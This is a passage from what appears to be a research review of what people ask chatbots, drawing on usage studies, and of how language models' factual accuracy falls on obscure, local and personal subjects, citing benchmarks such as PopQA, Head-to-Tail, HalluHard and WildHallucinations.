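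The categories describe the kind of help a user wants, so requests that involve facts appear in several of them. "How do black holes work?" counts as tutoring. "Write a three-paragraph essay about Abraham Lincoln" counts as writing, although the essay will mostly be claims about a named person. "What's the best streaming service?" counts as information-seeking, although it has no single right answer. The share of messages in Seeking Information could therefore be higher or lower than the share in which a false statement could mislead someone.

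Chatterji and colleagues separate Seeking Information from Practical Guidance by asking whether the answer should be the same for every user. The qualifying times for the Boston Marathon are information, while a training plan for a particular runner is guidance. This distinction is sensible for studying how people use a product, but a benchmark that drew its questions from Seeking Information would leave out most personal questions.

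The newer reports classify conversations in the same way. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* uses 53 categories instead of 24, but they are still types of task. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) introduces a label for the kind of output that each conversation with its model Claude produces. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January to September 2025. In a blog post of the same title, Costa-Gomes and Spielman (2025) explain that Microsoft's system extracts only a summary of each conversation, from which they learn its topic and intent. Such a summary may omit the name of a clinic or a local shop.

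People use chatbots differently at work. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) reports that general information questions make up about 10% of the use of Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, the version for companies, while editing text makes up almost a quarter. A chatbot can still make a false statement when it shortens a report that an office worker has pasted in, but a benchmark of closed-book questions would not detect it.

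### Personal use and local needs in four countries

Researchers outside the companies can read conversations if users donate them. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, which has the same title as the OpenAI study, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to export their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. Personal use made up 55.0% of the conversations in Nigeria, 55.4% in Pakistan, 61.5% in India and 63.7% in Brazil.

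"Personal" here covers everything that is neither work nor coursework, including a question about Napoleon asked out of curiosity. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella took the label from Anthropic, whose *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) puts personal use at 42% of conversations on Claude.ai in February 2026, up from 35% in November 2025. Neither study's figure is a share of questions about users' private lives.

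Because OpenAI's categories are broad, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also grouped the conversations by similarity, without choosing topics in advance. They used a model to turn the opening of each conversation into a list of numbers, grouped conversations with similar numbers into 500 small clusters per country, and merged those into 36 to 53 topics. Health and wellness was the largest topic in India (8.0%) and Brazil (9.2%), while translation between Urdu and English was the largest in Pakistan (7.2%). Current affairs came second in Nigeria (7.0%). Earning money online was among the top five topics in India and Pakistan, and religious questions were prominent only in Nigeria and Pakistan.

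These needs are local, but the subjects of the questions may not be. A Brazilian may ask ChatGPT about diabetes because a doctor's appointment is hard to get, but diabetes is as well documented as any subject in medicine. A question about which nearby clinic is open on Sunday does have a local subject. The topics don't separate these two kinds of question, and they don't show whether a Nigerian's question about current affairs concerns the president or a ward councillor.

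Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also used a classifier to find conversations in which users express feelings or reflections, and the share it found rose from a few percent to about a fifth in every country. The one-fifth figure is too high, because a human reader agreed with only 35% of the classifier's "expressive" labels. The classifier also caught 78% of the conversations that the reader labelled expressive. If both rates hold for the whole collection, the true share is nearer 9%.

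One of the researchers read 100 conversations per country and found a request in nearly all of them. One user lists symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does. Another, in Nigeria, has paid a large sum to an online seller who has stopped replying, and asks what to do. A benchmark would include the question about the medicine but not the symptoms, even though the symptoms determine which facts about the medicine the user most needs.

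The participants do paid micro-work online, two thirds of them are men, and many are students, so the shares don't represent the four countries as a whole. Recruiting micro-workers probably inflated the number of questions about earning money online. Heavy users also account for a disproportionate share of the conversations, since the average participant contributed 162 and the median participant 60.

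Other evidence supports the prominence of health. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that it was the leading topic on phones in every month and at every hour. Microsoft AI's *Health Check* notes that people ask about their relatives' conditions as well as their own. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), which uses another collection of donated histories, reports that health's share of conversations was 33% larger with GPT-4o than with the older GPT-3.5, while programming's share was 52% smaller.

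Many health questions name no particular person, place or firm, so the fame of an entity has little to do with how hard they are. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) uses a more helpful division, separating requests for general information, such as how a medication works, from questions about a user's own symptoms and test results. A textbook is enough to answer the general questions but only part of the personal ones, because the rest depends on the patient.

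### Local subjects in Australian conversations

*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to listing the subjects themselves. The study used WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access to a chatbot. Australia was the recorded country for 37,845 of the conversations. A language model identified 1,288 of these (3.4%) as explicitly about Australian places, institutions, laws, firms or culture.

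| Domain | Share of the 1,288 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Culture and media | 25.5% | The Matildas football team, Gallipoli, the Melbourne International Comedy Festival |
| Work | 19.1% | Jobs at Qantas, Sydney Trains and local councils |
| Consumer services | 16.1% | Warranty disputes with LDV Australia, complaints about Costco Australia |
| Education | 14.1% | Term dates in New South Wales, university entrance ranks |
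| Law and government | 11.2% | Australian Consumer Law, the tax office, Brisbane City Council |
| Travel, housing, healthcare, immigration and other | 14.0% | Port Stephens, the suburbs of Ormeau and Thornlands |

The 3.4% figure probably understates how often users needed local knowledge. Ma and colleagues told the model to be conservative in doubtful cases, and people often leave out where they are. A tenant in Brisbane who asks how much notice a landlord must give needs to know Queensland law, but the question doesn't mention Australia.

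The figure is also a share of all conversations, three quarters of which asked ChatGPT to produce something, such as a translation or a story. Only 13.9%, or about 5,300, asked for information or advice. If all 1,288 local conversations had been among those, explicitly local subjects would have made up about a quarter of them. The real share must be well below that, because many of the local conversations were requests to write a job application or a complaint.

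Some of the users may not have been in Australia. Persian accounts for 11.3% of the conversations and Yoruba for 3.1%, far more than expected from the languages Australians speak. People elsewhere may have reached the site through Australian servers, and would have had little reason to ask about Australia.

The examples also show that local subjects are not necessarily obscure. Gallipoli and Qantas are famous well beyond Australia. Many people in New South Wales know of Fair Trading NSW, a consumer regulator that several users asked about, though most people elsewhere don't. Term dates appear on an official website, but they change every year, so a model without web search may have been trained only on old ones.

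### Which questions contain a checkable fact?

The table below labels users' questions by what a checker would need to know, so that they can be compared with benchmarks. A *famous* subject is near the top of any popularity ranking, and an *obscure but documented* one ranks low but has a reliable public source. A *local* question depends on where the user is, or concerns something known mainly to people nearby. A *personal* question depends on the user's own circumstances, and a *private* one concerns a person or matter with no public record. Some examples come from OpenAI's instructions to its classifier, some adapt cases from the studies above, and the others are invented.

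| Question | Label | Does it contain a checkable fact? |
|---|---|---|
| Who was president after Lincoln? | Famous | Yes, with one short answer |
| What's the best streaming service? | Famous | No, although prices and catalogues are checkable |
| At which town does the River Yare reach the sea? | Obscure but documented | Yes |
| When does the school term start in New South Wales? | Local | Yes, for a given year |
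| What time does the café on my street close? | Local | Yes, if the checker knows the street, but perhaps only by asking the café |
| Does ice reduce pimples? | No particular entity | Yes, from medical evidence |
| Here are my symptoms. What does my new medicine do? | Personal | Yes for the medicine's usual effects; its suitability depends on the patient |
| A seller took my money and went silent. What can I do? | Personal and local | Yes for the complaints procedure |
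| My wife is mad at me. What should I do? | Personal | No |
| What does my neighbour do for a living? | Private | There is a true answer, but no public source for it |

A conventional benchmark could use the questions about Lincoln and the Yare unchanged. Its builders would have to add a year to the question about term dates and a name and town to the one about the café, which would make both easier to check but less like what people type. They would drop most of the personal questions because each question must have one agreed answer, even though a false statement about a medicine or a complaints deadline could harm a user.

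The best response to the question about the neighbour is to say that the answer isn't known, but a plain accuracy score would count that as a failure. Benchmarks that include only questions with documented answers give a model no credit for recognising when it has no basis for an answer. If users often ask about private people, that ability matters more than these benchmarks suggest.

### What search queries can add

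Chatterji and colleagues describe information-seeking on ChatGPT as a very close substitute for web search. Search logs go back much further than chatbots do, but their figures need careful reading when used to fill gaps in the data on chatbot use.

One common measure is the share of queries that name an entity. It includes queries from people who type a website's name just to open the site. Queries for people can also be ambiguous. Someone who types only "John Williams" may want the composer or a former classmate, but software that links names to Wikipedia will tend to choose the composer either way.

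A rare query can concern a famous subject. Almost nobody else may have searched for "How tall was Napoleon in inches when he died", even though Napoleon is famous. Rare queries could therefore make up a large share of a search engine's traffic even if most of its users asked about a small number of subjects. To estimate how much traffic concerns obscure subjects, a researcher would have to group differently worded queries by subject before counting them.

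Marketing articles often repeat the claim that 46% of Google searches are local. That figure is unsuitable for weighting a benchmark without a definition of "local" and a description of the sample. It might include every query that contains a place name, such as "capital of France", or only searches for a nearby business. Someone who searches for a plumber mostly wants a list of firms and their phone numbers, whereas a factuality benchmark would test a claim about one of the firms.

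People also phrase their questions differently for a chatbot. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella argue that users learned to leave out context with search engines and learn to add it with chatbots, because more context gets them a more useful answer. Someone with a rash might type three words into Google but three paragraphs into ChatGPT. Search logs are therefore better evidence of which subjects interest people than of the questions they ask chatbots.

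### A few popular subjects and very many rare ones

Two claims about users' questions sound contradictory. One is that people mostly ask about the same few things, and the other is that much of what they ask is obscure. A simple model shows how both can be largely true. Rank a million subjects by how often people ask about them, and suppose that the number of questions about the subject at rank *r* is proportional to

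1 / *r*^*s*

where a larger *s* means that interest falls away faster. The questions then divide as follows.

| *s* | Top 100 subjects | Ranks 101 to 10,000 | Remaining 990,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11% | 25% | 64% |
| 1.0 | 36% | 32% | 32% |
| 1.2 | 68% | 23% | 9% |

When *s* is 1, people ask about the top subject a million times as often as about the last one, and the 990,000 least popular subjects still receive nearly a third of all questions. A fairly small change in *s* moves that share to 9% or 64%. The share also grows with the length of the list. With ten million subjects and the same *s* of 1, everything below rank 10,000 would receive 41%. Knowing that attention is very uneven is therefore not enough to tell whether the less popular subjects receive a large or small share of questions.

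Wikipedia's river pages have the same combination, since two thirds of the page views went to rivers outside the 81 most viewed. Nobody knows whether questions to chatbots are distributed similarly.

The share of users who ask about an obscure subject can also be much larger than the share of questions about one. If 10% of questions are about obscure subjects and questions are independent, a user who asks ten questions has a 65% chance of asking at least one about an obscure subject. If the share is only 1%, a user who asks 60 questions still has a 45% chance. Sixty questions is one for each conversation of the median participant in the four-country study.

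One person's questions aren't independent of each other. Some people may never ask about anything obscure, while others ask about their own town every day, and this clustering would reduce the proportion of users who ever ask about an obscure subject. But *Bowling with ChatGPT* reports that participants discussed a wider range of topics with ChatGPT over time. The longer people use a chatbot, the more likely they seem to ask about both a film star and a local school.

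### The distribution that nobody has published

No published log includes a breakdown of questions by how popular their subjects are, partly because of how companies protect privacy. OpenAI strips personal details from messages before classifying them, which probably removes the names of most private people. It then publishes the shares of messages by type of task, intent and work activity, which don't identify the subjects of the questions.

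Researchers can report popularity for questions they can read. *SPINACH* (2024), a set of real-world questions for systems that query Wikidata, includes a year of English Wikipedia page views for the entities in its reference queries. The counts range from 3,606,300 for Norway to 44 for the administrative divisions of Moscow. But SPINACH isn't a record of chatbot use, and a famous name in a question may only narrow its scope. For example, someone who asks for a list of lighthouses in Norway wants to know about the lighthouses, most of which are far less famous than the country.

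The closest data on what people ask chatbots about is the set of 7,917 entities that Zhao and colleagues extracted from WildChat. The most common subjects were people, culture and entertainment, and computing, and the least common were the sciences. Just over half of the entities had no Wikipedia page among their sources, but their share of users' questions could be much smaller, because the set lists each entity once, however many users asked about it. If people asked about each entity with a Wikipedia page nine times as often as each entity without one, the entities without a page would account for only about 11% of the questions.

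Outside researchers could now do this count properly. WildChat is public, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella plan to give academics controlled access to their donated conversations. Matching the questions in both collections to page views would give a first estimate of how many concern little-known subjects, although neither collection is a random sample of what people ask ChatGPT.

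## How far does accuracy fall as subjects become less famous?

A language model learns facts by predicting text, and it gets another chance to learn a fact each time that fact recurs in the training text. Dante's birthplace appears on thousands of pages, but the founding date of a small town's museum may appear on only one or two. Accuracy should therefore fall as subjects become more obscure, and in nearly every test it does. How steeply it falls depends partly on the model and partly on whether the tester lets the model decline to answer.

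### Counting training documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, tested this idea on models whose training text is public. They used software to identify the entities in each document across 2.1 terabytes of text. For each question in TriviaQA and Natural Questions, they counted the documents that mentioned both the question's main entity and the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence.

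The largest model, BLOOM-176B, answered about 25% of the TriviaQA questions correctly when around ten documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and more than 55% when around 10,000 did. The number of documents that mentioned the subject, with or without the answer, predicted accuracy less well. It did not predict accuracy at all for questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents.

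The document count is a rough measure. When the researchers read one counted document for each of 300 questions, only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

Questions about obscure subjects are not hard to answer from a page, which is some evidence that models do worse on them because of training. Human annotators who could read the relevant Wikipedia page were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues then tested the effect of training directly by training a model with 4.8 billion parameters and training it again without the documents relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the text. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, and both did badly on questions that had few. The second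 model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which may account for a little of the loss.

Accuracy on rare facts rose slowly as BLOOM models got larger. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters, over five million times as many as BLOOM-176B, to match human accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents.

### Page views and popularity tiers

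Few developers publish their training text, so *When Not to Trust Language Models* tested whether a subject's page views could predict accuracy instead. Ten models answered the PopQA questions without search. The correlation between the logarithm of a subject's page views and whether a model answered correctly was about 0.4 for the strongest version of GPT-3 and about 0.1 for one of the smallest models.

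GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. A much smaller model, with 6 billion parameters, answered 15% of those 4,000 correctly. The researchers concluded that making models larger mainly improves accuracy on popular subjects.

The effect of fame also depended on the type of fact. Accuracy on questions about film directors rose steadily with page views. On questions about which country something is in, accuracy was high throughout and showed no trend, probably because models can often guess the country from the name. A benchmark with many guessable questions will therefore understate how much less models know about obscure subjects.

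Head-to-Tail (Sun et al.) counted wrong answers and refusals separately. The last column below shows the share of attempted questions that the model got wrong.

| Model and tier | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.4% | 37% |
| GPT-4, torso | 33.4% | 19.7% | 46.9% | 37% |
| GPT-4, tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 46% |
| Llama 2 70B, head | 16.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% | 65% |
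| Llama 2 70B, torso | 13.2% | 33.0% | 53.8% | 71% |
| Llama 2 70B, tail | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% | 86% |

GPT-4's accuracy halved from the most famous subjects (the head) to the least famous (the tail). Its hallucination rate, the share of all questions it answered wrongly, also fell, because it declined to answer almost two thirds of the tail questions. When it did answer a tail question, it was wrong more often than when it answered a head question. Llama 2 declined about as often in every tier, so it gave more wrong answers as subjects became more obscure.

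Accuracy differed widely between fields. GPT-4's accuracy on films was 59.3% in the head, 55.0% in the torso and 10.9% in the tail, whereas on books it was 22.8%, 24.3% and 16.9%. GPT-4 also made many mistakes on famous subjects, answering only 46.0% of questions correctly even in the most popular tenth of the head.

### The gap in newer models

Those models are now several generations old. Braslavski and colleagues asked GPT-5 and two small open models to write about rivers, natural disasters and car models. Another model checked the claims in their answers against each subject's Wikipedia page. The table gives factual precision for famous subjects (the head) and obscure ones (the tail).

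| Model and language | Rivers | Disasters | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, English | 0.74 → 0.50 | 0.88 → 0.63 | 0.77 → 0.63 |
| Llama 3 8B, English | 0.58 → 0.25 | 0.72 → 0.43 | 0.53 → 0.32 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, English | 0.61 → 0.27 | 0.74 → 0.42 | 0.58 → 0.35 |
| GPT-5, Chinese | 0.50 → 0.35 | 0.45 → 0.39 | 0.45 → 0.40 |
| Llama 3 8B, Chinese | 0.39 → 0.15 | 0.48 → 0.27 | 0.33 → 0.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Chinese | 0.43 → 0.18 | 0.45 → 0.27 | 0.40 → 0.23 |

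In English, the checker could not support 12% of GPT-5's claims about famous disasters (the head) and 37% of its claims about obscure ones (the tail). The small models' precision fell more than GPT-5's in every class.

The results also weaken the earlier conclusion that larger models improve mainly on popular subjects. GPT-5's precision was 0.16 higher than Llama's on head rivers and 0.25 higher on tail rivers. Its lead was also larger on tail disasters and cars than on head ones. Some of this lead may come from caution, since GPT-5 wrote about ten sentences on a tail river and Llama wrote about 14.

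*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) offers another explanation, based on 4 million responses from 13 models. It concludes that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts in its test, and that many of their errors were failures to recall a stored fact. These failures were disproportionately common for obscure facts. Letting a model reason before answering corrected a substantial share of them. The facts differ from those that Kandpal and colleagues used, but the result suggests that a model can store rare facts with far fewer than 10^18 parameters.

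Accuracy can still differ greatly between moderately known and obscure subjects. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses factual questions to estimate the size of closed models, groups entities by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover them. For founding years, average recognition was 0.533 for entities in six to 15 editions and 0.259 for those in one to five. Entities founded since 2000 scored 0.26, against 0.40 for those founded between 1900 and 1950, which suggests new firms and venues are at a disadvantage.

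### How much of the fall comes from the checking?

A claim can be true and still count against a model if the checker finds no support for it. This is more likely for obscure subjects because their Wikipedia pages are often short. When Braslavski and colleagues repeated the check with extra Wikipedia pages, the drop in GPT-5's English accuracy as subjects became less famous shrank from 0.24 to 0.13 for rivers and from 0.25 to 0.14 for disasters.

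However, most of the change for rivers came from the famous ones, whose score dropped from 0.74 to 0.66, while the score for less famous rivers rose only from 0.50 to 0.53. Extra evidence should not make a true claim less well supported, so irrelevant passages probably caused errors in the checker. The smaller falls in accuracy between famous and less famous subjects are therefore not necessarily the more reliable estimates.

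*LLMpedia* (2026) separates false claims from unverifiable ones in encyclopedia articles that GPT-5-mini wrote from memory. For subjects with a Wikipedia page, 68.4% of claims were true, 1.2% were false and 30.5% were unverifiable. For subjects without one, which the researchers checked against the web, 57.6% were true, 0.6% were false and 41.8% were unverifiable. The obscure subjects had more unverifiable claims, but no more that were shown to be false. Some of the unverifiable claims must be false, but nobody knows how many.

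One test by Braslavski and colleagues avoids this difficulty. They compared the river lengths in the models' English answers with those in Wikidata. GPT-5's typical error (the root mean square) was 51 km for head rivers, 67 km for torso rivers and 99 km for tail rivers, even though famous rivers are generally longer, which leaves more room for error. Wikidata also contains mistakes, such as listing the Chicago River as 1.6 miles long when Wikipedia gives 156 miles. Even so, the pattern supports a real decline in accuracy.

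The Chinese scores are harder to interpret. GPT-5's precision falls less from famous to obscure subjects in Chinese than in English, but it is already low for the famous ones. The checker is also too strict in Chinese. When the researchers translated facts that people had already judged in English, the checker gave an average precision of 53.9%, compared with 61.7% from the human judges. Finally, the researchers asked in Chinese only about entities with a Chinese Wikipedia page, which excluded many of the most obscure ones.

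### Fewer facts instead of more errors

Giordano and Razniewski found a different pattern when they asked three models for everything they knew about 600 entities, grouped here by number of Wikidata statements.

| Model and measure | Fewer than 20 statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, precision | 0.757 | 0.745 | 0.792 |
| GPT-5.4, recall | 0.242 | 0.285 | 0.387 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, precision | 0.512 | 0.510 | 0.630 |
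| DeepSeek V3.2, recall | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.362 |
| Llama 4 Scout, precision | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.542 |
| Llama 4 Scout, recall | 0.075 | 0.059 | 0.081 |

GPT-5.4's precision barely changes with how well documented an entity is. The 3.5-point difference between its lowest and highest groups could be due to chance alone, since each figure is based on 1,000 sampled claims. But its recall is 60% higher for the best-documented entities than for the least documented. DeepSeek's precision improves by about 12 points for the best-documented group.

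The instructions given to the models probably explain much of the contrast with the results for rivers, disasters and cars. Giordano and Razniewski told the models to return an empty list for an unknown subject, and that a less popular one might have only five or ten facts. Braslavski and colleagues had the models write about every entity, and GPT-5 made nearly as many claims about a tail river (27 on average) as about a head river (30).

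Suppose a model has learned 24 facts about a famous river and 10 about an obscure one. If it writes 25 claims about each river, and all its guesses are wrong, its precision is 96% for the famous river and 40% for the obscure one. If it writes only the facts it has learned, its precision is 100% for both, but a user who asks about the obscure river gets 10 facts instead of 24. The same lack of knowledge can appear as low precision in one test and low recall in another.

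The choice of entities also matters. Even Giordano and Razniewski's least documented group leaves out subjects with short Wikipedia articles, and a language model also removed those it rated uninformative. Their checker could consult up to 20 web documents as well as the Wikipedia article, which gave it a better chance of confirming a true claim about an obscure subject. Running both sets of instructions on the same entities would show how much each difference contributes.

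Models that are allowed to return nothing still sometimes make claims about things that do not exist. Giordano and Razniewski also asked about 100 such things, including the "U-Bahn Dresden", an underground railway. GPT-5.4 made claims about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 about 43 and Llama 4 Scout about 91. GPT-5.4 was also sometimes too cautious, returning nothing for 32 of 100 real people, perhaps because its safety training discourages it from discussing individuals.

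Obscure real items can cause models more trouble than invented ones. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asked short questions about artworks by lesser-known artists and papers with fewer than 50 citations, along with matching questions about invented works. Models declined to answer more often when the item was invented. The researchers suggest that a real but obscure item appears in the training text often enough to make a guess seem worthwhile, but too rarely to make it reliable.

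### The same question about a famous and an obscure subject

Studies usually ask different questions about famous and obscure subjects, and the questions about obscure subjects may be harder for other reasons. *ComparisonQA* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with 283,455 questions that each fit two entities of the same kind, one with many recorded relationships in DBpedia and one with few. For instance, a question about a university's main field of research might fit both a famous university and an obscure one, with different answers. GPT-4o mini wrote the questions and the multiple-choice options from DBpedia's descriptions. Three graduate students checked 200 pairs and approved 95.5% of them for both entities.

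All 16 models did worse on the less documented entity. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.9% to 86.5% and GPT-4o mini's from 84.8% to 72.8%. The open models lost about 6 to 15 points.

The multiple-choice format makes these gaps look smaller, because random guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. If GPT-4o guessed whenever it could not recall the answer, it recalled about 92% of the answers for the well-documented entities and 82% for the others, a gap of ten points instead of seven.

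Zong and colleagues then retested the answers that a model got right but was unsure of, or got wrong but was confident in. In the retest, the model had to judge each of the four options true or false and get all four right. After the retest, GPT-4o scored 79.9% on the well-documented entities and 55.9% on the others. The retest rule probably widened the gap, because models are less sure about obscure subjects, so more of their correct answers on those subjects had to pass the retest.

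Pairing rules out the wording of the question and the kind of subject as explanations for the fall. Other explanations remain possible. For example, most of what people have written about the obscure entity may be in another language. But the retraining experiment by Kandpal and colleagues changed the training text and kept the questions the same. Together, the two studies are good evidence that how often a fact appears in training causes much of the fall in accuracy, though neither shows how much of the fall it causes in a current model.

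### Errors that come with fame

Models also make mistakes because a subject is famous. Barack Obama was born in Honolulu but built his career in Chicago, so a model's training text very often mentions him with Chicago. A model asked where he was born may therefore answer "Chicago".

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, looked for such errors in two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model completed 12,293 sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". The researchers then blocked the model's later processing from using the subject's name and measured how much the probabilities of possible answers changed. A large change meant that the answer depended on what the model had learned about that subject. They classed a wrong answer as an associated error if it depended on the subject more than correct answers did on average,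 and as an unassociated error otherwise. An example of an unassociated error is a wrong city that the model picks for someone it has learned nothing about.

| Llama 3 8B's answers | Least viewed subjects | Most viewed subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated errors | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated errors | 94% | 34% |

There were far fewer errors in total on more famous subjects, but associated errors rose from about 1% of all errors on the least viewed subjects to 29% on the most viewed. Associated errors are also harder to detect. Cheang and colleagues tested several methods that use a model's internal activity or its confidence to detect false answers, and scored each by how often it ranks a random error as more suspect than a random correct answer (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On Llama, the methods scored 0.86 to 0.93 for unassociated errors but only 0.48 to 0.69 for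 associated ones. After the model was trained to decline instead of giving wrong answers, it declined 82% of the prompts that had led to unassociated errors but only 33% of those that had led to associated ones.

Larger models probably make fewer such errors, so these percentages are not a reliable guide to GPT-5 or its successors. But a benchmark of only obscure subjects would produce hardly any associated errors, so it could miss a kind of mistake that people encounter when they ask about famous subjects. It could also make methods for detecting errors look better than they are.

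### Does web search close the gap?

Search lets a model look up facts it has not learned. In tests by Kandpal and colleagues, models did worse on rarely documented facts than on common ones until they were given the right Wikipedia passage. They then did better on the rarely documented facts, so the remaining difficulty is finding that passage.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* added the top paragraph from a Wikipedia search to each PopQA question. This helped mostly with obscure subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model of 2.7 billion parameters with search beat GPT-3 without it. Search corrected 17% of GPT-3's answers but turned another 10% from right to wrong. The retrieved paragraph contained the answer in 88% of the cases where search corrected an error and 14% of the cases where it introduced one. Searching only when a subject's page views fell below a threshold worked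 best, with an accuracy of 46.5%.

The search systems used with language models can also do worse on less famous subjects. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that dense retrievers, which match a question to passages by learned similarity of meaning, systematically miss some rare entities. Earlier researchers found that dense retrievers did much worse than BM25, an old method that matches words, on the obscure subjects in EntityQuestions.

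Better systems have narrowed the gap, at least for people with a documented biography. In *ADAM* (2025), GPT-4 without search correctly answered about 65% of questions about the least popular people and more than 90% of those about the most popular. Adding retrieved documents raised most of the closed models' scores above 95%. Retrieval also helped the small open models a lot, but did not entirely remove the effect of popularity.

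Current products do well on short questions about obscure subjects if the answer is on the web. Fan and colleagues cite 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search. About 3% of SimpleQA's own answers are wrong, so the score can't rise much further. Someone who wants the founding date of a Colombian municipality can probably get it from a chatbot that searches the web.

Longer answers to specialised questions are much less reliable. HalluHard, the benchmark by Fan and colleagues, tests models in 950 conversations about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions in each. Outside programming, the tested model must cite a source for every factual claim, and a claim counts as a hallucination if the source does not exist or does not support it. The rates below are the share of claims that are hallucinated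 or, for programming, the share of responses that contain an invented package, function or argument.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
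| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average error rate, but the best configuration still had an error rate of about 30%. Search helped most with research papers and medical guidelines, and did little or nothing for GPT-5.2 on law. On research questions, it cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims whose cited source failed the check from 38.6% to 7.0%. Even with search, 29.5% of its claims went beyond what the source supported. Opening the right document is evidently easier than reporting its details correctly. Many papers were also available only as PDFs that the models could not open from the search results.

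The rate counts true claims with the wrong source as well as false claims, so a rate of 30% does not mean that 30% of the claims were false. It also doesn't measure the effect of fame, because HalluHard includes both well-known papers with more than 1,000 citations and little-known ones, and many of its legal and medical questions are not about a particular entity. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since these tests, so the figures describe products from around the start of 2026.

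## How accurate are models on subjects from real conversations and on local and personal questions?

Researchers wrote or generated most of the questions behind those results. Other tests are closer to ordinary use because they start from what people typed into chatbots and search engines. The best recent evidence on local questions comes from the US midterm elections of November 2026, when several organisations checked what chatbots told voters.

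### Names taken from real conversations

WildHallucinations, from 2024, was an early attempt to test models on subjects that users had mentioned. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 extract the proper nouns from English messages in WildChat, then had GPT-4o check the list and remove names with more than one meaning. They searched Google for each name, saved the text of up to ten web pages, and dropped names that had no usable page. This left 7,917 entities with an average of six saved pages each, and 52% of the entities had no Wikipedia page. They range from Nigeria and the Boston Celtics to Jeyam Driving School and a beer called Lunatic Fridge IPA.

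Fifteen models wrote a paragraph about each entity, and software checked the claims in it against the saved pages.

The researchers compared eight of the models on entities with and without a Wikipedia page, and all eight did worse on those without. Scores dropped most for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. Even Command R and Command R+, which could search the web, did worse. This comparison used the strict score, which counts a refusal as a failure, so some of the drop may come from models refusing more often.

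The models declined at different rates, so Zhao and colleagues also compared five of the best on the 5,891 entities that all five wrote about.

| Model | Claims supported | Paragraphs with every claim supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.1% | 39.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 93.7% | 39.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 93.7% | 33.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 93.4% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.9% | 34.5% |

The two columns differ so much because each paragraph contains many claims. GPT-4o made about 27 per paragraph over the whole set, so if 4.9% of claims lack support, an average paragraph has 1.3 unsupported claims. If these were scattered at random, only about 26% of paragraphs would have none. The actual figure is higher, so the unsupported claims are concentrated in some paragraphs.

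The first column makes the models look more accurate than they are, because some claims could hardly be false, such as the claim that the University of Cambridge is a university. The second column makes them look slightly less accurate than they are, since about a fifth of the GPT-4o claims marked as unsupported turned out on review not to be mistakes. The shared subset is also easier than the full set, where GPT-4o's factual precision was 92.3%.

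WildHallucinations took its names from real conversations, but users had not necessarily asked for what it requested, a paragraph about each one. Someone who mentioned a driving school may have wanted its phone number or help writing an advertisement for it. A model asked for a paragraph can keep to the facts it has learned best, which it can't do when asked about the school's fees. WildHallucinations therefore shows how well 2024 models could describe the things people mention, but it probably overstates how often they could answer a precise question about them.

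### Whole questions from real conversations

Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FactBench*, kept the users' own prompts. They took them from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations that people had with various models in 2023, and cut 516,771 English prompts down to 1,000:

1. They removed prompts with anonymised parts (31%) and duplicates (12%), which left 294,333.
2. They grouped the rest by topic and dropped the 48.5% that fitted no group, in order to exclude niche requests.
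3. They kept prompts whose answers a web search could verify, which left about 70,000.
4. Two models rated these for clarity and for interest to a broad audience, among other things, and about 4,200 passed.
5. They chose the prompts whose original answers had the highest hallucination scores, then removed unsuitable ones by hand.

The second and fourth steps exclude many obscure and local subjects, which should raise the scores of models tested on the finished set. The fifth step lowers them, because it selects prompts that had already led to errors. The hallucination score for an answer is

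(*U* + 0.5*D*) / √*V*

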